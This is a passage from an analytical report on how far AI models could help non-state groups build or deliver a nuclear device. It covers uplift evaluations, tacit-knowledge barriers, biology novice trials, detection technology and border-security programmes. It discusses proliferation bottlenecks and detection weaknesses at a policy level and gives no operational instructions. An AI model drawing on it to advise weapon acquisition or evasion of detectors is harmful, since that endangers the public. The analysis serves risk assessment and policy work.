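3. The harm would be severe.
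4. The harm is new, in that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A nuclear explosion in a city plainly meets the third and fifth conditions. OpenAI does not say which of the others it thinks nuclear risk fails, but it mentions physical obstacles, including access to fissile material and specialised equipment, which affect whether AI could really cause the harm. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which affects whether the risk can be measured.

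These are very different grounds for not tracking a risk. The physical obstacles are a reason to think that the danger from AI is small, but the difficulty of measuring the danger is no evidence of its size. A risk that a company can't measure might deserve more caution for that reason. OpenAI seems to recognise this to some extent, since it proposes in its framework to heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model turns out to speed up access to a nuclear threat significantly without detection.

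OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, counts nuclear attacks among the risks OpenAI must assess, and repeats almost word for word the reasons the company gave for its position in 2025. It sorts models into three tiers by how much they could help with weapons. The lowest tier covers models that add little to public information. The descriptions of the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats, such as helping a beginner make a known biological agent. So a model that could guide a beginner through the design of a nuclear device would not clearly belong in either upper tier.

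In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again because a model called Astra had come close to the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). How much attention a developer gives a risk depends a good deal on whether a test can trigger a warning about it, and there are many such tests for cyberattacks.

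### Why nuclear tests are less open than biological ones

American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. Livermore gave its three physicists high-level security clearances because they would not otherwise have been allowed to keep their own ideas. Nearly sixty years later, the National Security Archive found that government reviewers were still withholding the conclusions about whether the design was practicable, and even the list of public works the physicists had read.

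The same rule hinders an AI company at every step of a test. To write realistic questions, the company needs to know which problems hold up a weapon designer, and the people who know are not free to tell it. It also needs the correct answers to grade the model's. If a model produced something correct and new, the company might have a secret that it couldn't publish, keep on an ordinary computer or show to an outside reviewer. A careful company therefore asks about the parts that are safe to discuss, where a model is least likely to make a difference.

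The tests of o1 show the contrast with biology in a single document.

| In OpenAI's tests of o1 | Biology | Nuclear and radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 46 compared the model's answers with those of experts, and six used it for a week | Nine held 42 conversations with it |
| Who wrote the questions | Several outside organisations | One nuclear engineer at MIT |
| Human scores for comparison | Yes, on several tests | None |
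| Tests already published by others | Yes | None |

Secrecy is one cause of this difference. Researchers can turn a failed experiment described in a biology journal into a test question, but nobody can do that with a failed weapon design. OpenAI also gives biological threats priority because it considers them especially severe, and a pathogen has no equivalent of the fissile material that a nuclear group must obtain first.

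The secrecy has affected which parts of the pathway the industry studies, and is one reason the 2025 workshops covered only theft and sabotage. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that, because the main bottleneck is material rather than knowledge, stress-testing security at nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than testing AI models. That is reasonable advice about what to prioritize, but it would be circular to then treat the shortage of design tests as evidence that design is a minor problem.

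A lack of public warnings is weaker evidence of safety in this field than it would be elsewhere. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some current model would substantially help with design (the numbers here are again invented). In an open field, researchers who discovered such a danger might publish it seven times in ten, and might raise a false alarm about a harmless model one time in twenty. If the outsider then heard nothing, the estimate should fall to about 7 percent. If secrecy meant that only one real finding in ten became public, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 19 percent. Silence would then be almost no evidence of safety, and it wouldn't be evidence of hidden danger either.

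Governments can do the tests that companies can't. The American and British AI safety institutes examined o1 before its release, and NIST, the US standards agency, published their findings. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Testing a model's nuclear weapons knowledge would need the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (August 2025) reported that the agency was working with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on a tool to detect whether an AI system was giving out nuclear weapons knowledge that someone could misuse. Such a partnership brings weapons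 experts together with the model's developers, but a tool that flags dangerous conversations doesn't measure uplift.

The government could repeat the Nth Country Experiment with AI. It could give one team of young physicists the public literature and another the same literature plus a frontier model, then have weapon designers judge both results in secret. Comparing the teams' progress would show whether the model saved them months or years, or improved the designs. Repeating the trial with people who had no physics degree would show whether the model made the task possible for beginners. Most of the results would have to stay secret. In the 1960s, Frank could say only that the team had used public sources and succeeded. Wellerstein's doubts show how little such a statement settles, so a new experiment would inform the public only if the government also released its criteria for success and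 how far apart the two teams had finished.

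## Can AI replace hands-on skill in fabrication?

A group with fissile material and a sound design would still have to work the metal, fit the parts together and judge whether the result was good enough. Some of the skill this takes is tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, observed that "we can know more than we can tell", according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in a CIA journal. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and children don't learn to ride from a list of instructions.

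A model that gives advice will add little if fabrication depends mainly on skill that people can't put into words, but it could add a good deal if they can describe most of that skill.

### The case that weapon making depends on tacit knowledge

The best-known argument is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), which draws on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. The two sociologists concluded that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. The physics textbooks would survive, but a later generation would have to learn the skills again.

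MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a study based on interviews with nuclear weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who still relied on personal judgement although they had some of the world's fastest computers. The book reports that a new designer with a background in relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. Senior designers taught junior ones face to face. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

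The quality of fabricated parts varied with the skill of the machinists, and automated machine tools did not entirely change that. Written specifications were never exact enough to guarantee an identical copy, so workers at the production plants learned to fill the gaps. Parts also got nicked and scratched, and someone had to decide which flaws mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

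The historical evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because practical jobs were harder than they had looked. The Soviet Union set out to copy the first American bomb using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and this took four years, slightly longer than the original. Officials questioned why the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, needed the 70 people he asked for, but he ended up needing many times that number. However, part of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium, which a group with stolen material could skip.

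Pakistan may be a closer comparison. Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. If so, Pakistan had the material and a proven design, but the gift seems to have done little to speed up its programme because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. Livermore's first two test devices failed in 1953, although its staff had access to the Los Alamos documents. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because the staff had also deliberately tried something new.

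MacKenzie also mentions evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, even when those countries had little personal contact with earlier designers. People can evidently recreate the skill without a teacher if they have enough time and money.

Consistent with this record, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and delay the result. Delay matters more to a terrorist group than to a state. If a group ran a 2 percent risk of discovery each month (an invented figure), two extra years of trial and error would give the authorities a 38 percent chance of finding it.

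### Does a crude device need the same skill?

The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed built compact, efficient weapons that had to work after years in storage, but a terrorist group could accept a much worse weapon. MacKenzie advises taking some of the designers' testimony "with a pinch of salt", because they were defending their profession and arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. Their most advanced weapons also left little margin for error. One interviewee said that much of the physics of larger, simpler weapons is "quite forgiving", and MacKenzie accepts that the role of judgement is more open to dispute for those weapons.

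Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their study, that nothing in their research rules out people putting together a crude device reasonably quickly if they are prepared to take short cuts. South Africa's small secret programme did this to some extent, but it belonged to a state, and American intelligence was able to follow it in reasonable detail.

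Their study is therefore strong evidence that a group could not reproduce a modern warhead from documents, but much weaker evidence that it could not build anything at all. A crude device would require a few people who could work the material safely and notice when something had gone wrong, rather than fifty designers with ten years' training.

### Why fissile metal leaves little room for practice

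Beginners in most crafts learn by making mistakes that ruin material. A group that had stolen barely enough material for one device could not learn this way, because replacing what it ruined would mean another theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a one in five chance of doing a job properly. With enough material for ten tries, the chance of at least one good result is 89 percent, even if the beginner learns nothing along the way, compared with 20 percent for a single try.

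Professionals also struggled with scarce material. When plutonium existed only in tiny quantities, Los Alamos hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling small samples.

The material is also dangerous to handle. Both metals are toxic and radioactive, and carelessness can start a chain reaction. An accident could kill the only members of the group who knew how to do the work, or send them to a hospital where doctors would ask questions. Practice on other metals would teach only part of the job, because they behave differently.

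An AI system could coach a beginner through many failed attempts at an ordinary craft, but with fissile metal it would have to keep the beginner from making a mistake on the first attempt.

### Can a model put the skill into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND Corporation, 2025), Brent and McKelvey reject the idea that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier to developing biological weapons. They argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier create a false sense of security. They break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities, such as getting materials and carrying out a procedure, and argue that people can describe these abilities in words, which a model can supply.

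Part of their evidence is the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb in 2011, before today's AI models existed. They also questioned three models from 2024 and found that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

Breivik's case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without a teacher. But Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded, so his case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, his notes describe repeated unexpected problems that he had to solve as he went. He could fail and try again. The poliovirus test assessed the models' advice, but not whether someone could follow it.

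Other biosecurity specialists hold a similar view. Harvard's Belfer Center expects models to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) treat tacit knowledge as a range of skills. Basic manual techniques, at the easy end, take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it. Working out why something failed when no document covers the problem, at the hard end, takes years. They argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only the easy skills.

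Allison and Herzog rely on the same idea when they suggest that AI could help states build nuclear weapons, though a state would have engineers who could use the advice.

Sceptics reply that words and pictures cannot give anyone practice. A model that works through text has only the user's description of the work to go on. A beginner who doesn't recognise a warning sign won't mention it, and may not know that an answer is wrong. The argument from data that Bajema and Zarka make about design also applies here, since nobody has recorded most manual skill.

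A model that watched through a camera could overcome some of this. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study, many scientists said they would like a hands-free assistant they could talk to during physical work, and some wanted it to interrupt when they were about to make a mistake. To do that, a model has to know what a mistake looks like, and even in biology the images are often unclear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a test of 100 routine tasks because existing tests, built on images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. Hardly any footage of people working fissile metal is public, so a model would have far less to learn from than it does in biology.

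### What happened when beginners tried it

No published experiment has tested AI help with nuclear fabrication. The nearest evidence comes from biology, where researchers have put beginners in real laboratories.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual filters against misuse.

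Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got no instructions and were not told which supplies to use. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

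The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed them. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, although the difference could have been due to chance. People with AI finished that task about six days sooner.

The results were very different for written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI more than tripled beginners' accuracy when they answered questions and solved biology problems on a computer.

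| Share of beginners who succeeded, or of answers they got right | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written and computer tasks | about 5% | over 17% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted far higher completion rates, 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

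Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

A reanalysis of the result has weakened what first looked like strong evidence that hands-on skill is the barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 60 people with AI got as far as requesting materials. Of these, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

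Many people therefore failed before their manual skill mattered, often because of bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. If perfect advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be a large improvement, but more than half would still have failed. The estimate may also be too high, since people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful workers.

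*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a Los Alamos pilot in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a genetic engineering task using either the internet alone or the internet and a reasoning model. The pilot was too small to detect a modest effect. Internal studies by Britain's AISI are more worrying. They found that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts in working out what had gone wrong, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The finding about beginners doesn't show how many would have succeeded without a model, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells.

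### What carries over from biology to metalwork

The gap between written tests and laboratory work probably carries over to fabrication. A model's high score on questions about metalworking would be weak evidence that a beginner could do the work with its help. The reanalysis also suggests that wrong advice and lack of skill can be hard to tell apart, since both end in a failed attempt.

The success rates in biology experiments don't carry over to work with fissile metal. Cells multiply, supplies are cheap, and a participant who ruined a sample could start again the next day. People who assembled DNA could send it for analysis and get the result within 24 hours. Jia and colleagues say that many biological procedures tolerate a fair amount of error and that teaching material is easy to find. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. Very few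 people have worked with fissile metal, and most of them did so at secured sites and signed secrecy agreements.

The models in the trial seem to have helped most where good instructions were plentiful. Growing cells takes manual skill, but many guides and videos explain it. Assembling the DNA required the right plan for an unusual case, and the models of 2025 often got this wrong. Making a nuclear device would also take manual skill, but the public instructions are poor. A model's mistakes would be harder to spot, and the group would have less chance to recover from them.

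Metalwork is easier in some ways. Machining is a common trade, so a group may already have a member with years of practice on ordinary metals. According to MacKenzie, workers can also check machining quality without damaging the part. They can't check everything about a weapon this way, though, and the group could not test the finished device without using it.

Hong and colleagues also gave their participants a laboratory, supplies and eight weeks to make as many attempts as they could, and nobody was looking for them. A terrorist group might have longer, but it would have to set up its own workshop in secret. The trial therefore measured AI's effect on skill alone. This is useful for comparing causes, but it leaves out much of what a group would have to do.

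Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three central tasks was a 1.32-fold improvement, again with a range that includes no effect. Bunn's example gives a group with material a 0.4 chance of making a workable device. If the same improvement carried over to fissile metal, a rough calculation would raise that chance to 0.53 and his ten-year risk of an attack from 29 to about 37 percent. The true effect for fissile metal could be much smaller, for the reasons above, or larger with newer models.

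### Could automated tools or robots do the work?

If AI can't teach the skill, a machine might make it unnecessary. Dennis describes how this happened with a common method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get the method to work. Later, companies built the skill into a machine, and today's users only need to learn to run it.

Automated machine tools have already replaced hands-on skill in much ordinary metalwork, and AI could help a beginner program them. MacKenzie's evidence that such tools still depended on skilled machinists is more than thirty years old, and the tools have improved since. But companies build skill into a product when enough customers will pay for it, and hardly anyone outside governments needs a machine for working fissile metal. A group would therefore have to adapt equipment meant for materials that are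 safe to handle and easy to replace. The doubts about 3D printing parts of an enrichment plant apply here too.

Biology also shows how much hands-on work robots can do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where a user describes an experiment in ordinary language and AI agents plan it and run the equipment. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the tacit knowledge their users need. But people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when some of the equipment failed, so the laboratory relied on their expertise instead of the user's.

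General-purpose robots are less advanced. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a system that lets a robot follow instructions in a laboratory, but it reports tests mostly in simulation and only four benchtop tasks on a real robot. The paper warns that such tests leave out the contamination, worn equipment and unexpected failures found in real laboratories. In metalwork, a robot that dropped or spoiled a part could waste material the group could not replace.

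Automation could still reduce the need for hands-on skill over time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on laboratory automation tasks. As machines take over more of a physical job, more of the remaining work is giving them the right instructions, which is better suited to AI.

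Each machine would also increase a terrorist group's risk of discovery. Governments control exports of some advanced tools, and a seller may ask what the buyer makes. Complicated machines need installation, spare parts and repairs, so an outside technician may have to visit the workshop. Even if an AI system explained an error message, the group would still have to get and fit any replacement part.

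### Hiring a machinist

A group could instead recruit someone who already has the skill. A good machinist can feel or hear that something is wrong and stop before it gets worse. But that person would see the material or the parts, might work out what they were for, and might then refuse or go to the police. A machinist who didn't know the purpose might handle the material carelessly. Experience with ordinary metals also wouldn't fully prepare anyone to work with this material.

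AI could matter most here by making it unnecessary to recruit a machinist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group's own members have a 0.2 chance of building the device, and that a hired machinist would raise it to 0.5 but bring a 30 percent risk of exposing the plot. The group's chance with the machinist would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. To do better without the machinist, the group would need AI coaching to make its members more than 1.75 times as likely to succeed. That is above the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, but within their plausible range. If the machinist also used AI, the group might do better still, since an experienced worker is more likely to notice when its advice is wrong.

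## Does AI make it easier to move and deliver a device, or to detect one?

A group that had built a working device would already have overcome the obstacles most analysts consider hardest, but it would still have to get the device to its target undetected. In Bunn's example, a group with a workable device has a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it, the highest chance he gives any stage.

AI can add little to the risk at this stage, because Bunn already puts the chance of successful delivery at 0.7. If AI made delivery certain to succeed, his ten-year risk of an attack would rise from 29 to about 39 percent, compared with about 60 percent if AI made fabrication certain to succeed. Defenders have more to gain from delivery than attackers, because halving the 0.7 would cut the risk to about 16 percent.

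### Why these stages get less weight

Moving a device takes vehicles, a few reliable people and a plausible reason for the journey, but no physicists or specialised workshop. Criminals regularly move contraband across borders. The smuggling chapter of the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) concludes that non-state groups could use well-established criminal pathways to move nuclear weapons, material and equipment, despite the defences governments have added since 2001.

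A plot may require several moves, and each still risks discovery. Stolen material has to reach a workshop before anyone can build a device, perhaps while a government is already searching for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot requires four journeys, each with a 5 percent risk of discovery. The chance of discovery on at least one journey is 19 percent. If better planning cut the risk of each journey to 4 percent, that chance would fall only to 15 percent.

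The National Academies call moving a device over a long distance to a target in the United States "problematic", partly because terrorists would probably want to keep complete control of it throughout. A group that lost its only device would have no replacement, whereas a drug smuggler can lose one shipment in ten and still make a profit.

Levi gives border checks and police informers more weight than most analysts do. If he is right and the chance of delivery is closer to 0.3 than 0.7, help that made delivery certain could more than triple it. But such help would have to overcome searches, informers and bad luck, and AI advice does little about any of them.

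### How governments search for nuclear material

Border defences use two main kinds of equipment, radiation detectors and imaging machines. Fissile material gives off radiation, and its density makes it show up brightly in an X-ray image, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*. Vehicles and containers pass through a large fixed detector called a radiation portal monitor. When it sounds an alarm, officers use handheld detectors to find and identify the source, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains. Imaging machines let officers look for suspicious objects inside a container without opening it.

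The United States has built much of the world's detection network. It has about 57,000 radiation detectors at home, and more than 60 other countries have received American equipment, according to HSToday, a homeland security publication. The programme abroad began in 1998 on the Russian border and has deployed more than 5,000 portal monitors, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. 107 countries have also endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led agreement to intercept illicit shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods.

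Detectors are only part of the defence. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, reports that most seizures of nuclear and radioactive material come from targeted operations and police investigations, away from official border posts. This partly reflects where smugglers go, and monitors may also deter people from using the crossings that have them, which seizure counts would not show. But it suggests that police acting on a good tip find more material than detectors used to screen everyone.

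The National Academies criticise American detection efforts for focusing almost entirely on official ports of entry, although criminals also smuggle goods elsewhere. They found that no agency is in overall charge of detecting and intercepting nuclear material, that funding and staffing are uneven, and that many developing countries lack the means to stop nuclear material crossing their borders.

### What AI adds for an attacker

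A language model can suggest a route, compare timetables, fill in shipping forms and translate messages. Map applications, freight companies and travel websites already do nearly all of this, and an experienced smuggler knows things that none of them can provide, such as which driver will keep quiet. For an ordinary journey, AI therefore probably adds little to what these tools and people already offer.

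Gupta and colleagues ran a trial whose nuclear exercise included taking the material across a border, and they found no substantial uplift from AI. The participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about professional smugglers, though a professional would seem to need AI even less.

A model also lacks the information that matters most during a journey, such as whether police are following the vehicle or whether a member of the group has become an informer.

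An AI agent might help more by replacing people who would otherwise know about the plot. But arranging transport takes few people, so an agent would replace fewer of them than it might in fabrication or production.

The National Academies list remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and image-recognition software among the technologies that have given terrorists new capabilities. But most drones on sale can carry only light loads, and the Academies describe weapons built by states, not improvised ones, as relatively small, rugged and transportable. An unmanned vehicle could also remove the need for someone willing to die, but terrorist groups have often found such people. Drones matter more for attacks with conventional explosives, which a group can divide into small amounts and use repeatedly.

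### Fewer false alarms

Most radiation alarms have innocent causes. Some building materials are naturally slightly radioactive, and hospitals and industry ship radioactive sources every day. *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory* (Ford, Hague and colleagues, 2019) explains that search teams using more detectors are more likely to encounter a real threat, but also encounter more harmless sources. The paper describes using machine learning to filter out the harmless sources and give a person a short list to check.

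The best measured improvement comes from radiation portal monitors in regular use. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) analysed data from the monitors run by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and adjusted each one to suit its own characteristics and its usual cargo. About 1,300 monitors were in use, according to PNNL (2016). Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016) reports that the laboratory had finished the work at the 26 top seaports and 16 critical land crossings. Alarms from harmless cargo fell by an average of 78 percent at seaports and 44 percent at land crossings, as ExecutiveGov also reported.

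Suppose, with invented numbers, that a port has 10,000 false alarms a year and its officers have 1,000 hours to investigate them, or six minutes for each. A 78 percent reduction would leave 2,200 false alarms and 27 minutes for each. Officers are more likely to recognise a real threat when they have more time and no longer expect every alarm to be false.

The result shows what better software can do, but PNNL's data analysis predates today's models by years, so it doesn't show what current AI would add. The published figures also cover only false alarms, which can be reduced just by making a detector less sensitive. A full evaluation would have to show that the adjusted monitors still found real threats at least as often as before. The laboratory may have tested this, but public accounts give no figure.

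Newer detection methods are mostly still in research. McFerran's *Breakthrough Performance with Context Constrained Radiation Measurements* describes a Livermore laboratory project in which a machine-learning system would use other sensors or a person's observations to identify its surroundings and adjust its analysis immediately. The project's summary predicts a dramatic improvement but reports no field results.

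New equipment isn't always better. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that replacement radiation portal monitors would arrive late and had given more false alarms in tests than the existing ones. Most of the old monitors can last until at least 2030 with good maintenance and spare parts, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Finds That Legacy RPMs, With Proper Maintenance, Can Last Until 2030*.

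Defenders have a large collection of scan data that attackers lack. About half of the countries with American monitors have sent data from them to Oak Ridge, which has received readings from a billion scanned items. The laboratory reviews these readings for maintenance problems, but researchers could also use them to train a model to recognize ordinary traffic. The readings include very few examples of smuggled weapons material, so researchers would have to add simulated ones, and a model that did well on simulations might do worse at a real border.

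### Reading cargo images

Customs officers can't study an image of every container, so they choose which ones to inspect, largely with software that estimates risk from shipping records. The National Academies think AI is becoming mature enough to compare images with cargo manifests routinely. If a manifest listed furniture but the image showed something much denser, the system could alert an officer. Officers could then spend less time on containers whose images matched their manifests and more on others.

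AI might make it practical to scan every container. In 2007 Congress required that all containers bound for the United States be scanned before they were loaded abroad, but homeland security secretaries have waived the rule every two years. A study cited by the National Academies simulated different inspection policies using records of more than 900,000 containers at two of the world's largest terminals. It found that targeted inspections cost an average of $110 each, while a charge of $15 per container could pay for scanning all of them automatically on arrival.

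Those prices are closer than they look, because inspecting 5 percent of containers at $110 each averages $5.50 per container shipped. Universal scanning would cost nearly three times as much in total but cover twenty times as many containers. The study assumed that machines could clear most of them without a person, and better image analysis would matter for that step.

PNNL says it has helped CBP develop and deploy several machine-learning algorithms for cargo scanning, which work alongside human analysts. It gives no figures for how many threats the algorithms find or miss. Most of CBP's searches are for drugs and other contraband, and success at finding those wouldn't prove that the software could recognise a nuclear device.

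The shortage of working scanners is a more immediate limit than the software. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP had bought 150 large scanners from 2020 through 2024 but had installed only 50, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Another 43 were in storage, and the agency could not say what had happened to five. The delay was partly because some scanners interfere with radiation monitors. The department tested a fix in a factory in December 2025 and planned a trial at a large border crossing by the end of 2026, GAO reports. If it works, CBP expects to begin deploying it in 2028.

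### Intelligence and police work

AI could help detection most by combining scattered information, because most seizures come from investigations. A travel record, a bank transfer and an informer's report may each look harmless, and different agencies may hold them. In identification tests by Lermen and colleagues, AI agents connected fragments of text cheaply. Police can also legally obtain records that a terrorist group could not, so the same model should be more useful to the police.

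No published trial has measured whether an AI system finds nuclear smugglers. There are too few cases to train one on, and agencies would have good reason to keep a success secret. The Department of Energy says its programme against nuclear smuggling is adding machine learning to cut costs and reduce the burden on operators, but gives no accuracy figures. The department also says AI could help the United States detect proliferation or help adversaries conceal it.

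A system that combined records would also need investigators to rule out false leads and follow up real ones, and partner countries willing to act on its warnings.

### American programmes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has been reorganising its detection work just as these tools become available. Until 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which bought detectors, trained local police and planned how the defences should fit together. Congress broke up the office in the department's 2026 spending act. The administration has proposed moving several of the office's former tasks again in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

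| Task | Where Congress moved it in 2026 | Proposal for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning of the detection network | The homeland security secretary's office | A new office in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Large border detectors | CBP | CBP |
| Portable detectors | The agencies that use them | The agencies that use them |
| Research | The department's science directorate | The new office |

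The office had 223 staff in September 2024, 200 a year later and 137 by the end of March 2026. Some of those who left may have moved to other government agencies.

The former head of the DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office argued against closing it in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks it sensible to give the portal monitors to the agency that uses them, but expects the mission to lose influence because a coordinator will replace an assistant secretary. The National Academies had complained two years earlier that nobody was in charge, and dividing the work among more agencies makes that problem harder to solve.

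Work abroad may also shrink. The Department of Energy asked for $136 million for its programme against nuclear smuggling in 2027, down 25 percent from $181 million. It says that Congress gave it more than it requested for 2026 and that the extra money will pay for projects in 2027. That may explain the cut for one year, but the department's projections stay below $148 million until 2031. It plans to concentrate on a limited number of priority countries and have them take over the running costs sooner. It also prefers equipment for police operations away from official crossings, which typically costs a fifth as much to deploy as portal monitors. This is reasonable given where most seizures happen.

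At the same time, the department requested $152 million more for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, a 31 percent increase. This budget pays for the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose specialists respond to nuclear threats, and for better tools to locate and disable a device. The increase would strengthen the last line of defence, while the cuts would affect programmes that might catch the material years earlier, before anyone has built a device. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reported that some senators had questioned the cuts to nonproliferation.

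### Which side gains more

AI probably gives defenders a slight advantage in transport and delivery. They have the detectors, data and legal powers to make use of better analysis, while AI improves attackers' tools that were already good enough. But the defenders' advantage depends on deployment. A terrorist can use a new model the day it is released, while the border agency doesn't expect to get a scanner fix that went through a factory test in 2025 until 2028. If governments let equipment and staffing decline, better software may make up for only part of the loss.

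The judgement that AI helps attackers little is the firmer of the two, because most of their tasks are ordinary. It would be weaker if cheap autonomous vehicles could carry heavy loads over long distances without attracting attention. The judgement that AI helps defenders is much less certain, because the only field measurement is ten years old and counts false alarms. Governments could test it by sending harmless radioactive sources through ordinary traffic and comparing how many of them officers find with and without the new software. They would have good reason to keep the detection rates secret, but they could publish whether the software helped.

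## What have terrorists used AI for so far?

Terrorists have used AI mostly to make propaganda, but they increasingly also use it to plan and carry out attacks with conventional weapons. The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram.

### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

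Juelich's July 2026 study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). She held them in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). She had already worked on the case for almost a decade, but said that getting people to talk about AI still took a lot of trust-building (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)). ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. So much of what they described concerns models that are now well out of date.

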